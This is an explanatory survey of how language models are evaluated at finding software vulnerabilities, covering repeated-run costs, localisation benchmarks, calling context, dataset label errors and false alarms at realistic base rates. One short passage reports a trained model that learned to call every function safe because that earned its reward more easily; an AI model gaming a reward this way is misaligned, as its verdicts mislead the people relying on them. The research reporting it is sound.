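But among the other reports from the larger test, Heelan noticed a similar flaw he hadn't known about, in the handler for logging off. o3 could not have found that flaw in the smaller test, which left the handler out. With more code, o3 became less likely to find the flaw Heelan was looking for, but it had a chance to find others. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

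### Repeated attempts and their cost

If each run finds a flaw with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* runs finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For this to reach 90%, *k* must be at least

$$\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

A 90% chance of at least one success takes 28 runs at Heelan's 8% success rate and 230 runs at a 1% rate. The 28 small runs would use about 760,000 input tokens, and the 230 large ones would use 23 million, about 30 times as many.

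Most of the small runs' apparent efficiency in this comparison comes from assuming that somebody already knows which handler contains the flaw. Without that knowledge, the search would need 28 runs on every handler. With 20 handlers of similar size, this comes to about 15 million tokens, and most of the saving disappears. With more than about 30 handlers, supplying all the code at once would use fewer tokens.

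The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every flaw, but a model may find one flaw easily and almost never find another. Suppose that it has a 16% chance per run of finding each flaw in one half of the set, and never finds the other half. Its average success rate is 8%, the same as o3's in the small test. But 28 runs would find nearly all of the first half, or about 50% of all the flaws instead of 90%.

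In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) ran 24 combinations of model and agent software twice each on a codebase whose flaws were not yet public. Depending on the model, an average run found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the two runs found together, so a second run was often worthwhile, though it added less for some models than for others.

Together, the 24 combinations found 265 confirmed security flaws. The most successful model, GLM-5.3, found 160 in its two runs, and 38 flaws were each found by only one model. More runs of GLM-5.3 would probably have found some of the 105 it missed, but adding a different model may be a better use of the money.

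Anthropic's search of OpenBSD shows how much failed runs can add to the cost. The successful run cost under $50, while all thousand runs together cost under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues warn that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. At about $20 a run, a $50 budget for finding the next such flaw would pay for two or three attempts.

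But the $20,000 search also produced several dozen other findings, so the full amount overstates the cost of finding this one flaw. Split equally among 40 findings, the cost would be $500 each, still ten times the upper limit for the successful run. An equal split isn't quite fair either, since the crash was the most critical flaw found. Anthropic also spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs over FFmpeg, which found several important flaws.

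An agent that started in a file near the flaw had a much better chance of finding it than the others did. The thousand runs therefore weren't repeats of a single test, as Heelan's were, and don't give a value of *p* for the formula.

### A benchmark for localisation

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), led by a team at Cisco, tested the search itself using 500 known flaws from 290 codebases. The agent sees each codebase as it was just before developers fixed the flaw. It is told the general type of weakness, such as failing to clean up user input before putting it on a web page, but is given no details about the specific flaw.

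The agent can list, search and read files, but it can't run the program. It gets 15 commands, and then it must name the files that contain the flaw. The correct answer is the set of program files that developers changed to fix it.

The score is F1, which combines precision (here, the share of named files that are correct) with recall (the share of correct files that the agent named):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

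If developers changed three files and the agent names two, one of them correct, its precision is 50%, its recall is 33% and its F1 is 0.40.

The team ran 27 models three times each. The best, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 0.229. In a breakdown of 500 attempts, GPT-5.5 named exactly the right files in 10%, at least one right file in another 26%, and no right files in the remaining 64%. For 38.4% of the flaws, none of the 27 models named a correct file.

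The average score across all models fell from 0.598 on codebases smaller than 100 kilobytes to 0.058 on those larger than 10 megabytes. The smallest group had only 20 tasks, but every model did worse as codebases grew. The order of the models stayed mostly the same, so a test on small codebases would have ranked them fairly well but greatly overstated how often they succeed on large ones.

Larger codebases may also be harder for other reasons. Priyanshu and colleagues found that searches went better when a few large files held most of the code, probably because the agent could reach the relevant lines in fewer commands.

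Some features of the benchmark make the models look worse than they might be in practice:

- Fifteen commands are very few for a codebase of more than 10 megabytes. Of all the imperfect attempts, 32.3% ended with the agent at or near that limit and no answer.
- An agent gets no credit for finding a different real flaw of the same type.
- A repair can change files that were not themselves flawed, and an agent loses points for leaving them out.

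On the other hand, the agents knew what type of weakness to look for and didn't have to prove their answers were right. None of the 27 models was from Anthropic. The scores are good evidence that a short search of a large codebase often fails, but they aren't an estimate of what Mythos or a search of a thousand runs would achieve.

Training for the task helped a great deal. Antares-3B, a specialised model with only 3 billion parameters, scored 0.223, nearly as high as GPT-5.5. But on the repaired codebases, where the right answer was to name no file, Antares-3B was correct in only 3.4% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 27.9%.

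### Starting from a suspect function

Sun and Meng (2026), in *DREA*, tested a later part of the search. They collected 100 flaws in Python programs, each with a flawed and a repaired version. They always told the model which function to judge and which file it was in, so the model didn't have to rank files or choose a region. It could still explore the rest of the codebase to check a suspected flaw.

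The DREA harness divides this work between two models. The planner forms a hypothesis and sends the explorer a request for evidence. The explorer, a smaller and cheaper model, searches the code and returns a summary. In one example, a function checks whether a user may publish documents but never checks the particular draft. The explorer finds that similar functions do check the draft, and that the default rule lets anyone publish. The planner can then infer that an attacker could publish someone else's draft.

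Sun and Meng compared four set-ups using DeepSeek-V3.2. The false-positive rate is the share of repaired functions that the model wrongly flagged. The last column shows results from a paired test, in which the model succeeds only if it judges both versions of a function correctly.

| What the model could use | Recall | False-positive rate | Pairs correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The function only | 39% | 32% | 19% |
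| The whole file | 57% | 41% | 26% |
| The whole codebase, one model | 73% | 64% | 24% |
| The whole codebase, DREA's two models | 80% | 45% | 42% |

More code improved recall in Sun and Meng's test, but the models in Semgrep's test did worse when given a whole file. This is probably because Sun and Meng always told the model which function to judge, so the rest of the file could supply missing facts without hiding the target. Semgrep's models had to find the target in the file first. Extra code can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the tester tells the model where to look.

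The single model with search tools found many more flaws than the model with only the function, but it also flagged nearly two-thirds of the repaired functions. It read an average of 442,000 tokens per function, compared with 88,000 for DREA's planner. Sun and Meng suspect that the raw code overloaded it. That is plausible, but DREA also had a second model. They made the full comparison only with DeepSeek. With two other planners, DREA improved less over the model given only the function, from 26% to 34% of pairs with GLM-4.7 and from 21% to 30% with GPT-5.2.

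Recall also makes the improvement look larger than it was. Sun and Meng had another model check whether each correct verdict came with a correct explanation. With DREA, DeepSeek flagged 80 flawed functions and correctly explained the documented flaw in 36 of them. With the function alone, it flagged 39 and correctly explained 23. DREA roughly doubled the number of flawed functions it flagged, but raised the number it explained correctly by a little over half.

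Longer searches were not more successful. With DREA, DeepSeek used 37% more tokens on the flaws it missed than on those it found. Hard cases probably take longer and fail more often, so this doesn't show that the extra searching did harm. But it suggests that a larger token budget alone won't help when the model fails to see what its evidence means.

*VulContextBench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how much of the relevant code an agent opened and how much it recognised as important. Seven models were tested on 111 code changes, each of which had introduced a flaw into a real program. For each change, the agent had to explore the codebase and cite the code that showed whether the change was dangerous. GPT-5.5 opened 73% of the relevant code but cited only 36%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next opened 86% and cited 13%.

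An agent may understand more than it cites, so these figures probably exaggerate how much the models overlooked. Still, all seven opened most of the relevant code when given the change that introduced the flaw. The agents in Cisco's benchmark had no such starting point and often never named a correct file. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but a good starting point seems to help a lot.

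### Longer inputs in 2026 models

Heelan's results are from 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. Semgrep's comparison of files and functions is the clearest sign that longer inputs still reduced detection in 2026, but it doesn't separate two possible causes. A file contains more functions that the model might focus on, and a long input might also make the model read each line less accurately.

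Within a single function, length alone doesn't seem to make flaws harder to find. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI tools for programming, found that models detected flaws more accurately as functions grew from under 30 lines to over 90. The flaw's position in the function made no significant difference. Longer functions may contain more of the evidence. But 90 lines is far fewer than Heelan's 12,000, so these results provide little evidence about whole files or codebases.

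*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested models with different amounts of code from related functions and found mixed results. For C programs, only 3 of 12 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and in all three the models did better with less code. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Mini, was the most sensitive to the added code.

Galea Curmi and Wilde provide more recent evidence, from agents that were already reading through a codebase. In one experiment, they added the project's documentation and configuration files to the agent's instructions, whether or not they were relevant to the code under review. GPT-5.5 found an average of 86.5 security flaws per run without these files and 84.0 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

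The weaker models found fewer flaws with the added text, but the text may not explain the drop. GLM-5.1 fell from 71.5 flaws to 31.5, and Composer-2.5 from 91.5 to 69.0. GLM's runs without the text cost about five times as much as its runs with it, and Composer's about three times as much, so the agents had probably done much more work in those runs for some other reason. GPT-5.5's costs were nearly equal, which makes its result the most reliable of the three.

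Extra code probably still makes flaws harder for many models to find, though the strongest seem able to handle a fair amount of irrelevant text. None of these experiments changed only the input length while keeping the flaw and task fixed, so they can't show how much of the drop Heelan reported would remain with a newer model.

Newer models also seem to need less help with the search. In August, PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches security testing, reported that the firm Winfunc had used the open models GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 to find six flaws in the web server NGINX. PentesterLab thought the harness mattered much less than it had a few months earlier, when models needed detailed instructions on where to look. This is a second-hand account of one project and gives no success rate, but it is consistent with GPT-5.5's steady performance in the experiment with added documents.

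### Ranking files or scanning them all

A harness can avoid having to choose files by having the model examine every one, as nano-analyzer did. The model is then certain to see the right region, so the first factor in *P*(found) becomes 1. The remaining factor is the chance that the model recognises the flaw in a piece of code, which a test on that piece measures.

Reading an entire codebase can be cheap. Heelan's kernel code came to about 8 tokens per line. At that rate, the 7.5 million lines of the FreeBSD kernel would be about 60 million tokens. At GPT-OSS-20b's price in Fort's test, reading them once would cost about $7, and reading them 28 times would cost less than $200. The model's answers and any follow-up searches would add to this. A more expensive model would raise the cost much further, which is one reason to rank the files first.

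A scan of every file can also be more reliable than a free search. In July, PentesterLab (2026) described a test by Eddie Zhang on phpIPAM, a web program for managing network addresses. Zhang used an unpublished flaw, so the models couldn't have memorised it. An autonomous agent missed the flaw after almost 12 hours and 60 million tokens, and leading models found it only some of the time. A model running on Zhang's own computer, in a simple harness that scanned the codebase file by file, found it every time. One flaw is too little evidence for a general rule, but here a weaker model succeeded because the harness made sure it read the right file.

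Small models may benefit most when the search is divided up for them. When the security firm SRLabs gave Gemma 4 a single broad request, the model returned incomplete results and lost track of its instructions. When SRLabs split the same work into six narrow tasks that included file paths and search commands, the model produced usable findings with line numbers. If a person had chosen those file paths, they would count as supplied information in an evaluation. SRLabs found that this preparation could be automated, in which case it would be part of the system's own work.

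Like nano-analyzer, any scan of this kind can miss flaws that span several files and needs someone to pick out the correct reports.

Ranking saves money by leaving files until later or skipping them. The search can stop after a tenth of the work if the flawed file is in the top tenth of the list, but a search with a limited budget will never reach it if it is ranked near the bottom. Galea Curmi and Wilde's harness used a simple program to pick out about 150 suspicious files before any model saw the code. All 24 combinations could easily have missed a flaw outside those files, and the reported results would not show it.

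Anthropic later compared two ways of dividing up a search, using 45 agents to look for flaws in 15 open-source projects (PentesterLab, 2026). Independent agents were each assigned part of the code, while agents that shared a forum could choose where to look, specialise and follow up on each other's discoveries. The forum agents found many flaws that the independent agents missed, but the two sets of findings overlapped little. A success rate measured on assigned code may therefore poorly predict which flaws the same model will find when it chooses where to look.

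## Code outside the function that decides whether it is vulnerable

A search that reaches the right function can still miss the flaw, because the information needed to recognize it may be in the code that calls the function or in the code that the function calls. This is a problem for any test that gives a model one function and asks whether it is vulnerable.

### Callers and called functions

The TensorFlow Lite function from Risse and colleagues crashes when the number of pieces is zero (CVE-2021-29599 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities). The function has a safety check that stops with an error if the block of data doesn't divide evenly. But the check computes a remainder, which is itself a division, so it doesn't protect against zero.

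Whether a zero can reach the function depends on the calling context, which is the code that calls the function and determines its possible inputs. With the same function text, the program is safe if every caller rejects zero first, but vulnerable if one caller passes on a number from a file that an attacker can write.

The missing fact can also be in a function further down the chain of calls. *VULPO* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a flaw in the Linux kernel, CVE-2025-21982. The flawed function calls `devm_kasprintf` to build a piece of text in memory, then uses the result without checking it. If memory runs out, the result is null, meaning it points to nothing, and using it can crash the kernel. Neither the flawed function nor the declaration of `devm_kasprintf` shows that the result can be null. The null comes from a third function, which `devm_kasprintf` calls.

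Qwen3-4B, a small open model, consistently judged such code safe when given only the flawed function. It identified the missing check once the prompt included the other two functions. A larger model might have already learned the relevant fact in training, since `devm_kasprintf` is a standard part of a widely read codebase. It is much less likely to have learned the equivalent fact about a company's private code.

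Whether a function is vulnerable can depend on how its callers use its result. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the MariaDB database, CVE-2021-46666. The body of the flawed function is a single line that always returns "true", which marks an expression as constant. MariaDB's query optimiser relies on this value when it moves a condition from one part of a query to another. For some expressions the value is wrong and the database crashes, but a reader who sees only "return true" cannot tell that this will happen.

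Specialists in static analysis, the examination of code without running it, faced this problem long before language models. In 2022, Le and colleagues proposed separating manifest bugs from latent ones. An analyst can report a manifest bug without assuming anything about the callers. *How Far Have We Gone in Vulnerability Detection Using Large Language Models* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of a manifest bug, a short program that sets aside 10 bytes for text and then reads a line of any length into them. A latent bug does harm only if some caller lets the wrong input through. The division in TensorFlow Lite and the FreeBSD overflow are both latent bugs, and AISLE's prompt supplied the calling context for the overflow.

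This distinction concerns only callers. The Linux flaw is arguably manifest, because memory can run out no matter what calls the function, but a reader can't confirm the flaw without looking at other code. So even for some manifest bugs, the function alone may not contain enough information to show that the bug exists.

### How often the function is enough

Risse and colleagues measured how common this problem is in the datasets behind most published tests. They surveyed 81 papers and found that 88% used function-level classification, with the share rising from 57% in 2021 to 95% in 2024. Fifty-three of the papers used at least one of the BigVul, Devign and ReVeal datasets.

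The researchers randomly drew 300 functions labeled "vulnerable", 100 each from BigVul, Devign and the newer DiverseVul dataset. Two of the researchers, both software security specialists, separately judged every function. They read the repair and any public description of the flaw, and allowed themselves 15 minutes per function. The work took more than 150 hours.

They first checked the labels, agreeing on 82% of the functions and settling the rest by discussion. Only 151 of the 300 functions were the source of a vulnerability (39 from BigVul, 47 from Devign and 65 from DiverseVul), mainly because the datasets label every function changed in a security repair as vulnerable. For example, a repair that gives one function a new size limit may also require a small change in every function that calls it, and those functions get the same label too.

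For each of the 151 real cases, the researchers asked whether a reader could identify the flaw from the function alone. They agreed on 98% of the cases, and their final answer was no for all 151. In each dataset, between 43% and 52% of the flaws depended on other functions, and between 40% and 47% depended on the inputs that callers pass. Most of the rest depended on settings or variables shared across the program. The result is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling, because if 2% of such functions had been decidable alone, a sample of 151 would have included at least one of them about 95% of the time.

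They then took 90 functions that the datasets label as secure and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. From both results, they concluded that deciding whether a function is vulnerable requires further context for more than 90% of the functions in these datasets.

The result for secure functions is the weaker of the two, because it is easy to invent a caller that makes a function unsafe. Most of the code is in C, where almost any function that takes a pointer will crash if a caller passes an invalid one. Risse and colleagues looked for reasonable contexts, but deciding what is reasonable takes judgement.

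The result for flawed functions depends on a strict standard, since the reader had to be able to establish the flaw, not just suspect it. Code that copies data without checking its length is more suspicious than code that checks, even if no one has looked at the callers. A function-level test can therefore still measure whether a model notices suspicious code, but it can't fairly measure whether the model can tell if that code makes the program vulnerable.

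### High scores without the necessary information

Specialised models nevertheless scored very well on some of these datasets. To find out how, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each word appears in a function. It had no information about word order, so it could not follow what the code does. Training and testing it took 30 minutes on a laptop.

The table below gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, calculated over functions. The first two columns of scores come from the paper, and the other two are estimates for comparison. One is the score for flagging every function. The other is the score of an imaginary perfect detector that flags every real flaw and nothing else, and is therefore counted as missing every function wrongly labelled vulnerable.

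| Dataset | Best specialised model | Word counts only | Flag everything | Perfect detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BigVul | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Devign | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| DiverseVul | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Both estimates come from the same formula. If either precision or recall is 1 and the other is *x*, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2x}{1+x}.$$

A detector that flags every function has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of functions labeled "vulnerable", which is 4.5% in BigVul. The perfect detector has a precision of 1, and its recall is the share of "vulnerable" labels that are correct, which was 39% in the BigVul sample. This assumes that the samples are typical and that the "secure" labels are correct.

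On BigVul, the specialised model scored far higher than a perfect vulnerability detector could. Sampling error can't explain this, because a perfect detector would score only 0.66 even if 49% of the labels were right. The model must have learned to predict the labels from something other than the flaws, and the word counts contained most of the information it needed.

The F1 scores on Devign mean very little, because flagging every function as vulnerable scores about as well as the other methods. On accuracy, which is more useful here, the model using word counts reached 63% and the best specialised model 68%, while calling every function secure scored 52%. On DiverseVul, word counts were almost no use, so this experiment found no easy shortcut there.

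Researchers call such shortcuts spurious features, which correlate with the label in one dataset but have nothing to do with the reason for it. Suppose most of the flawed functions in a dataset come from a video player and most of the sound ones come from other programs. A classifier could then do well by flagging any function that contains the word "frame". It would also do well on the test set, because the test functions come from the same collection, and would fail only on a new program. A classifier can therefore predict the labels easily even when a function's code doesn't contain enough information to determine whether it is vulnerable.

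Risse and colleagues showed that such shortcuts exist but did not show that the specialised models used them. Their experiment also concerns classifiers trained on these datasets. A general language model that only receives a prompt cannot learn which words go with which label, though it may remember a famous flaw from its training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 single functions from three cleaner datasets, half of them flawed and half sound. It was right 51% to 52% of the time, about the same as guessing, and it flagged most of the sound functions.

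### Flaws that involve several functions

Labelling one function is also difficult because a flaw may not have a single location. *On the Effectiveness of Function-Level Vulnerability Detectors for Inter-Procedural Vulnerabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines 769 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, comparing the code that developers changed to repair each one with the code where the program first goes wrong. In 24.3% of cases, the two were in different functions, and the path between them ran through an average of 2.8 functions, including those two.

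One example is CVE-2015-8662, a vulnerability in the video library FFmpeg. A function that helps to decompress images reads the list entry at a position one below the number of compression levels. If that number is zero, the function reads outside the list. Developers fixed the flaw by adding a check to its calling function. A dataset that labels only the calling function as vulnerable would mark a model wrong for pointing to the place where the bad read happens.

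The 24.3% figure is compatible with the finding that all 151 flaws needed outside context. A function can contain both the unsafe line and the best place to repair it, yet be dangerous only because of its callers. The figure covers only 16 categories of flaw. For two of these, where a program fails to release memory or other resources, the researchers defined the point of failure as the end of the repaired function, so those flaws could never count as spread across functions.

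They also tested five older classifiers, all trained on function datasets. When set to catch 80% of the functions that needed repair, the classifiers wrongly flagged 76% to 82% of the others. Flagging 80% of all functions at random would do about as well. The test was hard because it included the repaired versions, which differ little from the flawed ones.

The classifiers' average F1 score was 18.7 points lower when they had to find the function where the failure happens. F1 fell mainly because these functions made up a smaller share of the test, which lowers precision even for random guesses. The rates of misses and false alarms hardly changed, so the drop is weak evidence for Li, Li and colleagues' conclusion that the classifiers were much worse at this task. The classifiers were poor at both tasks. Current language models may do better or worse, but the 24.3% describes the flaws and doesn't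 depend on the model.

### Giving the model the surrounding code

Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025) built the JITVul benchmark to test whether supplying the missing code solves this problem, and describe it in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*. It contains 879 known flaws of 91 types, each with a flawed and a repaired version of one function. "JIT" stands for "just in time", because the test imitates checking a function that a developer has just changed. The model knows which function to judge, so the benchmark still tests recognition rather than search.

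The researchers compared three ways of supplying code. In one, the model saw only the function. In another, a program added the five functions whose text was most similar to it, chosen from those that call it or that it calls. In the third, the model worked as an agent and could look up the function's callers, the functions it calls, and their code at any point. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, with a basic prompt and with an added instruction to solve the problem step by step.

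| What GPT-4o could use | F1, basic prompt | Pairs correct, basic prompt | Pairs correct, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The function only | 0.66 | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Automatically added code | 0.63 | 1.0% | 18.7% |
| Code looked up on demand | 0.58 | 17.6% | 19.1% |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4o had the best F1 score and the worst result on pairs when it saw only the function. It flagged nearly every function as vulnerable, and flagging all of them gives an F1 of 0.67 when half are vulnerable. It did badly on pairs because it also flagged the repaired versions.

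With the basic prompt, the agent did much better than the model without tools, but not necessarily because of the extra code. An agent already works in stages, writing down its reasoning before each step. When the model without tools was told to do the same, the agent's lead shrank from about 17 points to 4. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the lead was still 13 points with that instruction, so access to code may have helped it more. Adding code automatically did not consistently help either model.

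The best result was 20.2%, from GPT-4o-mini working as an agent with worked examples in its prompt. Tossing a coin for each function would get 25% of pairs right. The models did worse because they often gave both versions the same answer, usually "vulnerable".

JITVul may understate the value of context. Yildiz and colleagues didn't count how many of its flaws depend on other functions, and Li, Yu and colleagues object that many of its samples include little or no useful context. All its flaws come from PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset whose single-function repairs exclude flaws that developers could fix only by changing several functions.

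Li, Zhang and colleagues found in February 2026 that unsorted context can even lower accuracy. They trained two small code models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder, first on functions alone and then on functions followed by their callers, called functions and shared variables. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.2 points in all six comparisons. For UniXcoder on PrimeVul, it fell from 56.7% to 54.2%.

A likely reason is that the researchers limited the input to 1,024 tokens, the most that UniXcoder can take. Some functions nearly filled that space by themselves. The models often can't have seen much of the surrounding code, and what they did see may have been cut off. The experiment is good evidence against adding code indiscriminately to small models, but it provides little evidence about models that can read hundreds of thousands of tokens.

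In the paper's own method, GPT-4.1 writes a short security summary of each related function and variable, ranks them by relevance, and keeps the most important as context. A second model, Qwen2.5-Coder, is trained on written explanations of why functions are vulnerable or safe. It reached 65% to 74% accuracy on the three datasets, compared with 57% to 64% for UniXcoder on functions alone. Selected context did not help without the training on explanations. Qwen2.5-Coder is also much larger than UniXcoder, so part of the gain probably comes from model size rather than context.

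Li, Yu and colleagues also combined context with training. They gave Qwen3-4B the functions within two calls of the target, along with the relevant definitions and shared variables. Their test was stricter than JITVul's because the model had to identify the actual flaw and recognise that the repaired version no longer had it. Training raised the share of pairs the model judged correctly from about 7% to 22.6%, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.1, a model about 150 times larger.

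In one trial, the same researchers rewarded the model only for naming the correct category of flaw, or for correctly reporting none. The model ended up calling every function safe, because that was the easier way to earn the reward. Their final method therefore also rewards the model for pointing to the right lines and explaining the cause.

Most of these results come from models that are now old or very small. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-4.1 from early 2025, and CodeBERT and UniXcoder are older. Sun and Meng's DREA harness let a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, request evidence from the whole codebase, which more than doubled the share of pairs it got right. Newer models are probably better at using context, but nobody has repeated the JITVul comparison with one.

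### Asking for conditions in place of a verdict

Another response is to ask a model under what conditions a function would be vulnerable, instead of whether it is. Liu and Böhme proposed this in October 2026, in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*. For the TensorFlow Lite function, the correct answer would be that the program crashes if a caller requests zero pieces. That statement is true whatever the callers do, so the function contains enough information to support it. Böhme also worked on the study of the 151 functions.

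A method called CREED uses a single prompt. The model lists what the function does and what its developer must have believed for that behavior to be safe. It then judges whether each belief is reasonable and works out when the belief would be false. One test case is a sign-in function that returns the same error for an unknown email address and a wrong password, so that attackers can't discover who has an account. The developer presumably believed that the two cases look identical to an attacker. But the function does a slow calculation on the password only if the account exists, so an attacker can tell the cases apart by timing the response. Of the five methods compared, only CREED found this flaw.

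Liu and Böhme grade the reports with two measures. Recall is the share of known flaws for which at least one report gives the correct cause and conditions. Overhead is the number of reports that someone would have to read for each known flaw found:

$$\text{overhead} = \frac{\text{all reports}}{\text{known flaws correctly explained}}.$$

GPT-5.4, a model from another company, compared every report with the public description of the flaw and its fix. The researchers then checked all the matches by hand.

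They tested the idea on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from 2026, using 50 flaws from 45 projects in 10 programming languages. All of the flaws became public after the model's training cutoff. The table leaves out one older tool that could handle only two of the 50.

| Method | Flaws explained (of 50) | Reports | Overhead | Pairs correct (of 50) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Several agents that debate the reports | 21 | 69 | 3.3 | 20 |
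| Step-by-step prompt | 27 | 141 | 5.2 | 27 |
| The model's thinking mode | 34 | 384 | 11.3 | 26 |
| CREED | 39 | 310 | 7.9 | 33 |

CREED's lead of five flaws over thinking mode could be due to chance, although CREED also had the highest recall in a further test with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its advantage depends on how many reports a reviewer reads for each function. A reviewer who read only the first would find 27 of the known flaws with thinking mode and 23 with CREED. A reviewer who read two would find 29 with thinking mode and 34 with CREED.

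The 33 correct pairs are a far better result than any in JITVul, but the two tests differ in almost every way. JITVul required one verdict, while CREED could list several possible flaws and succeed if one of them matched. Only 10 of the 50 flaws were memory errors, the type that dominates the older C datasets. Many of the others were mistakes such as a missing permission check, which a reader can often suspect from the function itself. Still, the results show that a 2026 model can extract a lot of useful information from a single function when it can give conditional answers.

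The overhead figure applies only to functions with a known flaw. Most functions in a real codebase have none, but a model could produce several conditional reports for each of them. A reviewer would then have to read many more than eight reports per flaw.

Liu and Böhme also read the first report on each of the 50 flawed functions and judged 37 to be correct. Of these, 23 described the known flaw and 14 described a different real flaw, which developers had already fixed in 11 cases. In 3 of the 13 false reports, the model had overlooked something in the function that prevented the problem. In the other 10, it had identified the dangerous condition correctly, but a caller or a called function prevented that condition from arising.

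## False alarms when every function is checked

Almost every function in a real codebase is sound, so a false-positive rate that looks negligible in a small test can produce far more false alarms than correct reports.

### Precision and the base rate

The base rate is the share of all examined functions that are really flawed. Call it *b*, and write *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate. Among *N* functions, *bN* are flawed, and the model correctly reports *rbN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are sound, and it wrongly reports *f*(1 − *b*)*N*. Precision is the number of correct reports divided by the number of all reports, and *N* cancels out:

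$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}.$$

Suppose a model has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. On a balanced test of 1,000 flawed and 1,000 sound functions, it makes 900 correct reports and 10 false ones, so its precision is about 99%. Then it checks a codebase of 100,000 functions, 10 of which are flawed. It finds 9 of the flaws and wrongly reports about 1,000 sound functions. Its precision falls to about 0.9%, although its error rates are unchanged.

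A report from this model multiplies by 90 (0.9 divided by 0.01) the odds that a function is flawed. That is enough to make a flaw likely when the odds start at 1 to 1, as in the balanced test, but not when they start at 1 to 9,999.

The figure of 10 flaws is an illustration, because nobody knows how many a real codebase contains. With 100, precision would still be only about 8%.

For half the reports on the 10-flaw codebase to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 sound functions. Few people could run a test large enough to confirm a rate that low. A model that raises no false alarms on *n* sound functions may still have a true rate of up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, so confirming 0.009% would take about 33,000 sound functions with no false alarms. On a test with 200 sound functions, a model with a rate of 0.5%, more than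 50 times too high, would raise no false alarms over a third of the time.

### Adding a second filter

Checking every report again would reduce the false alarms. If a second filter with the same error rates reviews the 1,009 reports, it keeps about 8 of the 9 correct ones and 10 of the 1,000 false ones. Precision rises from 0.9% to 45%. A third filter would remove nearly all the remaining false alarms, but the search would then have missed almost three of the ten flaws.

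This calculation assumes that the filters make independent mistakes. The chance that a sound function gets past both is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{first wrong}) \times P(\text{second wrong} \mid \text{first wrong}),$$

and the second factor is 1% only if a function that fooled the first filter is no more likely than any other to fool the second. In practice, code that looks dangerous to one model often looks dangerous to another, and especially to a second copy of the same model.

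| Reports remaining | Correct | False | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After one filter | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| After a second filter with independent errors | 8 | 10 | 45% |
| After a second filter that accepts 30% of the false reports | 8 | 300 | 2.6% |
| After a second filter that repeats every verdict | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Correlation between the filters helps a little with the real flaws. The flaws that pass the first filter tend to be more obvious, so the second filter probably keeps more than 90% of them. But that saves at most one flaw, while there can be hundreds of false alarms.

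### The repaired FreeBSD function

In a paired test of the FreeBSD function, Fort gave each of six models the flawed version three times and the repaired version three times. The repair adds a check on the length of the incoming data.

| Model | Reported a flaw in the flawed version | Reported a flaw in the repaired version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
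| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

A seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, completed only some of its runs, and it also flagged the repaired version in the one run it finished.

Fort's original test contained only the flawed version, so it could not have detected this problem. The false-positive rate is the share of sound functions that a model wrongly flags, and the test had no sound functions. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have earned a perfect score. In the paired test, three of the six models answered "vulnerable" every time.

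A test that contains only sound code has the opposite weakness, because a program that always answers "safe" would pass it. Fort's test of this kind is a short Java program that looks vulnerable but discards the user's input. Of the 33 models he lists, many of them now old, 20 wrongly labeled it vulnerable in every run.

The models' most common argument against the repaired FreeBSD function was that an attacker could get past the new check by sending a negative length. This is wrong for two reasons. FreeBSD stores the length as a type of number that can't be negative, though a model can't confirm this from the function alone. Even if the length were negative, C would convert it to a huge positive number for the comparison, and the check would reject it. A model could have known the second reason without seeing more code.

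A majority vote over each model's three runs would not have helped much. Four of the six models would still have flagged the repaired function, the same two-thirds as in the single runs.

These results show that 100% recall on a flawed function is no evidence that a model noticed the missing check. They don't mean that two-thirds of the functions in a kernel would set off false alarms, because Fort tested only one function, and a repaired function resembles a flawed one more closely than ordinary sound code does. He also suspected that his prompt had encouraged the models to look for flaws.

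### PrimeVul's fixed false-positive rate

PrimeVul, the 2024 dataset of single functions, already included a metric meant to address this concern. Detectors at the time usually gave each function a number, and the user chose a threshold above which a function counted as vulnerable. A lower threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. PrimeVul's metric sets the threshold so that the detector flags at most 0.5% of sound functions, then measures the share of flawed functions it misses. A detector therefore can't do well by flagging everything. At that setting, the specialised models of 2024 missed most of the flaws.

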